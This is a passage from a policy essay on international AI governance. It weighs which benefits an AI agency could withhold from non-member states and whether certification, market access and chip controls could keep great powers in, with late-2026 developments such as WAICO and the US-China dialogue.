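The use of agents matters most if there is a dispute. Suppose the shop's agent orders 500 saddles by mistake and the shop refuses to pay for the extra 450. A court or arbitrator would have to decide whether the agent's order bound the shop. In 2024 the UN's commission on trade law adopted a model law on automated contracting, which countries can copy into their own legislation. It says that a contract is not invalid merely because automated systems made it. If the firms had agreed to arbitration, a 1958 convention would oblige courts in both countries to enforce the award in most circumstances. The United States and Italy are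 parties to that convention, and neither has to belong to an AI agency to use it.

A letter from Ohio can't reach Paraguay without help from a foreign post and customs service, and a satellite filing has to go through governments from the start. The saddle order, by contrast, can go from search to payment in a few minutes without involving an official in either country. Governments supply the laws it relies on, but they have to act only if something goes wrong or a physical object reaches the border.

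### Whether AI has anything like delivery or interference

Countries cooperate on post because they need their mail delivered abroad, and on radio because their stations can interfere with each other. AI gives them no equally basic reason to cooperate. A country with enough chips, electricity and engineers can train a model and use it in its own hospitals and offices without foreign consent. Most countries have to import the chips, but that makes them dependent on suppliers, who can refuse to sell even if the buyer's country and their own belong to the same organisation.

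An AI agent that works abroad needs a foreign computer to respond. This is a little like needing a foreign post office to deliver a letter, except that the computer's owner usually decides whether to respond. A Japanese hotel that wants Canadian guests will let their agents in, and the Japanese government would have to intervene deliberately to stop the hotel from doing so.

The closest AI equivalent to harmful radio interference is an agent that damages systems in another country. For example, a badly designed agent might send millions of booking requests to airlines abroad and leave real customers unable to buy tickets. The agent's owner might not notice the harm, so by Stein's test a rule against such behaviour would not enforce itself the way radio frequency rules do. This would be closer to a restraint problem, because each country would benefit from the others' caution but prefer not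 to take precautions itself.

Cross-border identity is a better candidate for cooperation. If an agent causes damage, the victim needs to find the person or company responsible for it, and a signature from an unknown key won't help much. Governments could agree to recognise each other's credentials for agents, much as they accept each other's passports. The technical part of such an arrangement already exists for passports, where ICAO runs a directory of the certificates that border officers use to check the chips. Governments can also exchange these certificates directly, so a state outside an identity system for agents might find another way to provide its keys. But members could still refuse to recognise its credentials legally, and a bank might then have to treat an agent from that country as unidentified and reject its payments.

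Liability depends even more on foreign governments, because a judgment is worth little if the defendant's property is in a country that won't enforce it. Members of a new agreement could promise to enforce judgments about harm by AI agents only for each other's citizens. This would hurt an outsider, but it would hurt the members too. If an American company's AI agent emptied an Italian company's bank account, the Italian company would want an American court to enforce its claim. A great power that is home to many of the companies that make agents will often be the defendant's country, and staying out might even suit those companies.

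Warnings about incidents come closest to the network benefit of the WMO and the influenza laboratories. Suppose a widely used model has a hidden flaw. A great power has a 50 per cent chance of finding it within a week, while each of nine smaller states has a 10 per cent chance. If they search independently and share what they find, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − 0.5 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.81.

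On its own, the great power would have a 50 per cent chance and a small state only 10 per cent. If the great power left, the other nine would together have a 61 per cent chance. Sharing helps everyone, but the great power gains the least, and the others lose much if it leaves. The numbers are invented, but the pattern would be similar whenever one country had much better laboratories than the rest.

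Members could keep a warning about a flaw in a model secret from a non-member country, at least for a few days. But secrecy could backfire, because criminals could use the flaw to attack that country's systems and then reach the members through them. A large country whose own company makes the model would probably hear quickly anyway, because the company would have to repair the flaw. The WHO's members had the same reasons not to shut American scientists out of its influenza meeting in 2026.

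Access to foreign markets is the easiest benefit to withhold. A government controls what companies may sell in its territory, and losing a large market would hurt even the biggest AI company. A ban would be harder to enforce on a model that anyone can download, but hospitals, banks and public agencies would still have to follow the law. Market access becomes more valuable as more countries accept the same approval. However, a government that imposed a ban would deny its own businesses a product they may want. If the best medical AI came from the United States, a European health minister would have good reason to look for an exception.

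### Which benefits members could withhold

In the table, an outsider is a state that belongs to no international arrangement on AI. The ratings are judgements about late 2026.

| Benefit | Who supplies it now | Could others withhold it from an outsider? |
|---|---|---|
| Connections between agents and tools | Companies, through the Agentic AI Foundation | No, because the specifications are public |
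| Checking an agent's signature | Software companies and private identity services | Hardly |
| Legal recognition of an agent's identity | Individual countries, with little coordination | Yes |
| Payments by agents | Banks, card networks and payment companies | Yes, through ordinary financial sanctions |
| Enforcement of contracts | National courts and existing arbitration treaties | Partly, but the existing treaties would still apply |
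| Published tests and incident records | Testing institutes, the OECD and standards bodies | No |
| Confidential warnings | Companies and allied governments | Yes, at some risk to the members |
| Acceptance of tests and certificates | Groups of regulators in particular industries | Yes |
| Access to markets | Each country, or the EU for its members | Yes, at some cost to the buyers |

Technical interoperability is already available without an intergovernmental agency, and a state that stayed outside one would keep nearly all of it. A government could block foreign AI agents' connections or refuse their payments, but it can do that today. The benefits that an agency's members could most easily withhold are legal recognition, acceptance of tests and access to markets, because all three depend on a government's permission.

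A company's access to foreign markets does not yet depend on whether its home country belongs to an AI body. The European AI Act sets requirements for the product and the company that sells it, so an American company can meet them regardless of which international organisations the United States belongs to. Under a *market-access condition*, governments would admit a product only if its home country also met an agreed standard. Until they adopt such a condition, American companies would not lose European customers just because the United States withdrew from an AI agency.

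## Whether an AI agency could make leaving costly

Governments could tie the benefits they control, mainly market access and the supply of advanced chips, to membership of an AI agency. Early proposals didn't try to do this. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2020) suggested an organisation that would host discussions and draft uniform standards, which states could follow or ignore without joining. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considered four possible bodies: a scientific commission, a standards organisation that might also monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access to AI, and a joint project on safety research. It listed persuading states to take part among the main difficulties for the standards organisation.

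### Certifying countries and shutting out the rest

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a way to make states want to join. Their International AI Organization would certify countries and leave companies to national regulators. In its strictest version, the scheme would work as follows:

1. **Standards.** A founding group of states agrees on minimum rules for civilian AI. For example, the rules might require licences for large training runs, for the firms that carry them out, and for data centres with more than 1,000 specialised chips.
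2. **National law.** Each state writes the rules into its own law, and its own regulator applies them to companies.
3. **Certification.** The organisation checks whether the state has adopted the rules and can enforce them.
4. **Import bans.** Certified states refuse AI products if any part of the supply chain runs through an uncertified state.
5. **Export bans.** Certified states also refuse to sell chips and other inputs for AI to uncertified ones.
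6. **Enforcement as a condition.** A state keeps its certificate only if its law contains both bans.

Suppose Chile had a certificate and Peru did not. A Chilean hospital couldn't buy diagnostic software from a Peruvian firm, or from a Canadian firm that had built its product on a Peruvian model. Peru could end the ban by adopting the rules, and its exporters would press it to do so.

The final step addresses a common weakness of sanctions, that each government would rather leave the punishing to others. A government that wanted to spare Peru would have to change its own law and risk its own certificate. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest that a few major states could start the scheme and that their trade bans would then draw others in. But the full proposal concedes that if a key market left, others might drop their bans and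 the scheme might not survive.

An AI agency would need to revise its rules often. Trager and colleagues gave 10²⁴ calculations as an example of a threshold for licensing a training run. A year later, Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reported that 10²⁶ had become a standard threshold, and put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵. Because a threshold can become a hundred times too low within a year, a member would have good reason to stay and keep its vote on revisions.

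Equal votes, as in the UPU and the ITU, might not satisfy the states that lead in AI. Trager and colleagues think powerful states may refuse to join without extra influence, such as weighted votes or permanent seats. They also expect the great powers' interests to diverge more over AI than over aviation or atomic power, partly because monitoring could let rivals learn about their companies' technology.

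### What the aviation precedent supports

The proposal draws partly on civil aviation. ICAO audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but leaves enforcement to national regulators. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country's oversight falls short of ICAO's standards. Trager and colleagues report that China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards, and that the European Union has a similar rule.

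In May 2021 the FAA downgraded Mexico's safety rating. Mexican airlines could keep their existing US routes but couldn't add new ones until the FAA restored the rating in September 2023. The penalty was for poor oversight and didn't depend on membership in ICAO, which Mexico kept throughout. Conversely, Aeroflot began flying to New York two years before the Soviet Union joined ICAO.

Aviation therefore provides good evidence that market access can make states raise their standards, but much weaker evidence that it can keep them in an organisation. An AI agency could limit certification to its members. But if a state left and kept its rules unchanged, the remaining members would have to ban products that were as safe as before. They would find that hard to justify to their own businesses, and perhaps under trade law.

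Mexico also needed the American market more than the United States needed Mexican airlines. The closest case of other countries overriding the American regulator came in March 2019, when Chinese and European regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the FAA did, after the plane's second fatal crash. They still let American airlines fly other aircraft. Governments will evidently refuse a great power's product if it looks dangerous and they can manage without it, but a ban on everything a country makes with AI would harm them far more than grounding one model of plane.

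Such a ban would also be hard to enforce. A foreign aircraft has to land at an airport, where officials can inspect it. But if a furniture maker used an uncertified model to design a chair, no customs officer could tell by inspecting it. Trager and colleagues accept that governments find software harder to control than physical goods. The ban would probably work best for products that already need official approval, such as medical devices.

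### Tests, chips and warnings as reasons to stay

If members accepted one another's safety tests, a large AI company would save little in fees, but it might save valuable time. Suppose its new model leads the market for nine months before a competitor overtakes it. If a foreign government insists on its own three-month test, the company loses a third of its best sales period in that country. Avoiding that delay would give the company a strong reason to lobby its own government to stay in the agency.

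This benefit exists only where the law requires a test before sale. Two governments can also agree to accept each other's tests without an agency, so a state that hosts leading developers might get most of the benefit from a dozen such agreements.

Access to chips would be a stronger incentive. Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, only states whose AI regulation met an international agency's standards could import the most advanced chips. A register would give each chip a unique identity, and auditors would make random checks. Belfield argues that AI's supply chain is even more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each dual-use good under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

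Access to chips can be limited to members, but it doesn't become more valuable to each member as others join. A chip in Kenya is no more useful when Norway joins the agreement, and if chips are scarce, Norway competes with Kenya for them. Chips would give members a reason to stay only as long as the suppliers' governments stayed too.

Denying chips also takes time to work. A state that gave a year's notice could stockpile chips before leaving, and its existing chips would keep running. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in four years. A state without new chips would fall behind the leaders, but it could still build systems as capable as those that had worried regulators a few years earlier.

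The United States already restricts access to advanced chips without an AI agency. On 16 November 2026 its Commerce Department issued rules on remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, on the news aggregator Head Topics, reports that shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences, except for companies headquartered in the United States. The aim is to stop Chinese firms from using American chips in other countries' data centres.

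An agency could help the United States by getting other suppliers to apply the same restrictions, but it would also give other governments a say in who could buy American chips. Since the United States can already decide this alone, it would need something valuable in return.

Shared warnings about dangerous flaws give a leading state little reason to stay, because it gains the least from them, as the last section's example with ten laboratories showed. It can also arrange to exchange warnings directly with other countries that have good laboratories. The United States and China have agreed to set up a direct channel for serious AI incidents, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026).

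### The sums for an importer and for a host

The condition for staying, *N* + *R* > *D* + *E*, can combine these benefits.

The table compares two hypothetical members of an agency that runs the strict certification scheme for members only and also limits the most dangerous training runs. One, a mid-sized importer, buys its chips and AI models abroad and exports some products that contain AI. The other, a host, is home to leading developers and chip suppliers. The figures are invented and are in millions of dollars a year. The first three rows add up to *N*, the benefit that a state could not replace.

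| | Importer, while the host is a member | Importer, after the host has left | Host, if the others enforce the bans | Host, if the others exempt most of its products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of chips and models lost by leaving | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Profit lost on sales to members | 1,600 | 800 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Value of warnings lost | 200 | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| Cost of replacement agreements (*R*) | 200 | 100 | 500 | 500 |
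| **Cost of leaving (*N* + *R*)** | **5,000** | **1,000** | **21,000** | **3,000** |
| Dues (*D*) | 5 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| Burden that leaving would remove (*E*) | 300 | 3,300 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| **Saving from leaving (*D* + *E*)** | **305** | **3,305** | **10,050** | **10,050** |
| Better choice | Stay | Leave | Stay | Leave |

While the host is a member, the importer would lose about sixteen times as much by leaving as it would gain. The limits do the importer little harm because it trains no leading models, and it badly needs the chips.

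The host does better to stay if it expects to lose more than 45 per cent of its $20 billion in profits by leaving. It should therefore stay if it expects the others to enforce the bans, but leave if it expects them to exempt nine tenths of its sales.

Once the host had left, enforcing the bans would require the importer to give up the host's chips and models, which are worth $3 billion a year to it. That would raise the cost of membership from $300 million to $3.3 billion. The agency would also have less to offer without the host, its largest market and the source of most of the benefits of membership. Enforcing the bans would therefore hurt the importer more than leaving the agency, so it would leave too. Trager and colleagues warn about this collapse.

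The result changes if a second host stays in the agency. Suppose its chips and models can replace all but $500 million of what the importer bought from the first host. The importer then saves $805 million by leaving but loses $1 billion, so it stays and enforces the ban. It would stay for any shortfall below $695 million. In this example, the remaining members' threat to exclude the departing host is credible only if they can replace about 77 per cent of what it supplied.

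The zeros in the host's top row rest on the assumption that it can still get chips after leaving, which may not be true of the United States. American companies design the leading AI chips, but factories in Taiwan make most of them, using Dutch machines. Taiwan and the Netherlands could badly damage American AI by joining a ban, but they rely on the United States for their defence, so they would be very reluctant to try.

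### Attaching safety limits to a useful service

Some researchers hope an agency's benefits could persuade states to accept limits on dangerous AI. States would join to get chips or market access and accept the limits in return. The International Atomic Energy Agency works roughly this way, since it both promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects it. Belfield proposes a similar dual mandate for an AI agency, which would share access and benefits while also developing safeguards and monitoring compliance.

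Under the condition, a state will accept such a bundle if its burden is smaller than *N* + *R* − *D*. For the importer, this limit is $4,995 million a year. For the host, it is $20,950 million a year if the others would enforce the bans, but only $2,950 million if they would exempt most of its products.

So the bundle most reliably binds importers, which have few dangerous projects to restrain. The nuclear bargain has the same bias, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five states that already had nuclear weapons keep them. An AI bundle could still help if it stopped dozens of other countries from building dangerous systems, but it would do little to restrain the leading developers unless their own governments wanted the limits.

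A host might stay in the agency and still break its rules. Limits on AI development are a restraint problem, so each leading state is tempted to break them in secret. Suppose the host can save $10 billion by breaking the limits, and the others will expel it if they find out. Expulsion would cost it $20.95 billion, so cheating pays if the chance of discovery is below about 48 per cent. If the host expects exemptions after expulsion, the cost falls to $2.95 billion, and cheating pays even if discovery is certain.

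Inspectors might do better than 48 per cent, because the largest training runs are hard to hide. In 2024, Belfield thought that a training run in 2030 might need 5 gigawatts, as much power as a city of a million people. Auditors could also send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for an undeclared project.

However, these methods work only if dangerous systems need enormous data centres, and Belfield accepts that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken his case. Trager and colleagues also leave out AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services, so a host could move a forbidden project to its defence ministry without breaking the rules.

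The postal dispute also suggests that a great power might get the limits weakened by threatening to leave. Suppose a host's exit would do the other members 100 units of harm, and weaker limits would do them 40 through added risk. By the formula from the postal case, they should accept the weaker limits if they think the host is more than 40 per cent likely to leave otherwise. In practice they might accept them at a lower probability, because the loss of chips would be immediate, while the added risk would be uncertain and easy to underestimate.

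A weaker rule may be worth having. The postal compromise, for example, still protected developing countries that send little mail. If a host objected to reporting incidents within three days, the members could allow it ten days and still learn a good deal. But if they had banned a type of system because one copy could cause a disaster, exempting the host would defeat the purpose.

Members could also apply a limit to products instead of countries, as ports do with ships under MARPOL. The host would then have to meet the limit for anything it sold to members, whether or not it belonged to the agency. If this kept half of the host's $10 billion burden in place after it left, staying would be the better choice once the host expected leaving to lose it more than about 20 per cent of its profits from members, instead of 45 per cent. But a rule about products doesn't cover a model that the host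 develops and uses only at home.

Two leading states might also run rival clubs. A second host makes the threat of exclusion credible if it belongs to the same agency as the first, but if it runs its own club, an importer that dislikes one club's limits can get chips and models from the other. The clubs might then compete for members by requiring less of them, which Pratt found that closely competing institutions generally do.

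Rival clubs need not divide the world completely. A country could join both if neither banned the other's AI, and the clubs could accept each other's tests. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small founding group could make a wider agreement easier, because its members would have an alternative if the larger talks failed. This is plausible when one group controls the markets and chips that everyone else needs. If two rival groups each had their own markets and chips, both could manage without a deal, so neither would be under much pressure to compromise.

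Finally, if an AI agency both shared warnings and restricted training, a dispute over the restrictions could damage the warning service. When the United States left the WHO over COVID-19 and other complaints, it also gave up its membership rights in the influenza network. An AI agency's founders could put the two jobs in separate organisations, much as the WMO helped to put climate assessments in a separate panel. But a state could then take the warnings and refuse the restrictions, which combining the two jobs was meant to prevent.

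The aviation model is a reasonable compromise. An international body could set standards, audit every country and pass on warnings, while national governments decided whose products to admit. A country that lost market access would still receive warnings and send its own. It would have less reason to stay than under the full bundle, but a quarrel over limits would do less harm. The evidence also fits this design better, since national regulators already enforce ICAO's standards this way.

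### Where governments stood in late 2026

At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump said that the United States was against global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His government had restricted access to American chips three days earlier, so it evidently accepts conditions on trade in AI when it sets them itself.

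At home, the administration prefers voluntary commitments. On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord has no legal force, and it offers other governments no benefit that they would lose by refusing to cooperate. If the audits proved reliable, foreign regulators might accept them, which could be a first step towards shared testing.

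The United States has been more willing to deal directly with China. In September, the two countries agreed to hold what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Business Standard). He also warned against illusions about their differences. At the summit, President Xi Jinping called for joint work on AI safety. The Chinese account included a promise of closer cooperation, but neither side announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

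A dialogue between two countries has no network benefit, because it adds no other members. Either government can end it by not turning up. The dialogue could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, and each country might learn about flaws that the other's laboratories had found. But if it works well, both governments will rely less on a wider agency for warnings.

China has also founded its own organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia, signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). None belonged to the G7 or the European Union, as The Business Times noted in *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*. Vietnam, Iran and several others signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's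 *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

By November WAICO had 38 founding members, and China had been the first to ratify the agreement, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. A Russian decree accepting the agreement took effect on 26 November, according to Klerk.ru, a Russian business site.

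WAICO's aims include wider access to AI technologies and services, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of former Soviet states. At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian official called for fair and affordable access to computing power and AI models for all countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. If China supplied these to members on better terms than to outsiders, members would have a good reason to stay. China would lose much less by leaving, because it would be the main supplier.

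Membership doesn't yet require a country to choose between China and the United States. Brazil and Indonesia signed the WAICO agreement, and both are on the reported list of countries that now need American licences for advanced chips. They have good reason to stay on friendly terms with both suppliers. If Washington made leaving WAICO a condition of a licence, the two countries' responses would show how much they valued membership.

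The UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance have a broader purpose. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", as Xinhua reported in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The panel resembles the scientific commission that Ho and colleagues described, and its findings could help governments agree on which dangers to test for. But a government that stayed out of the panel could still read its findings, as the United States can still read the reports of the climate panel it decided to leave in January.
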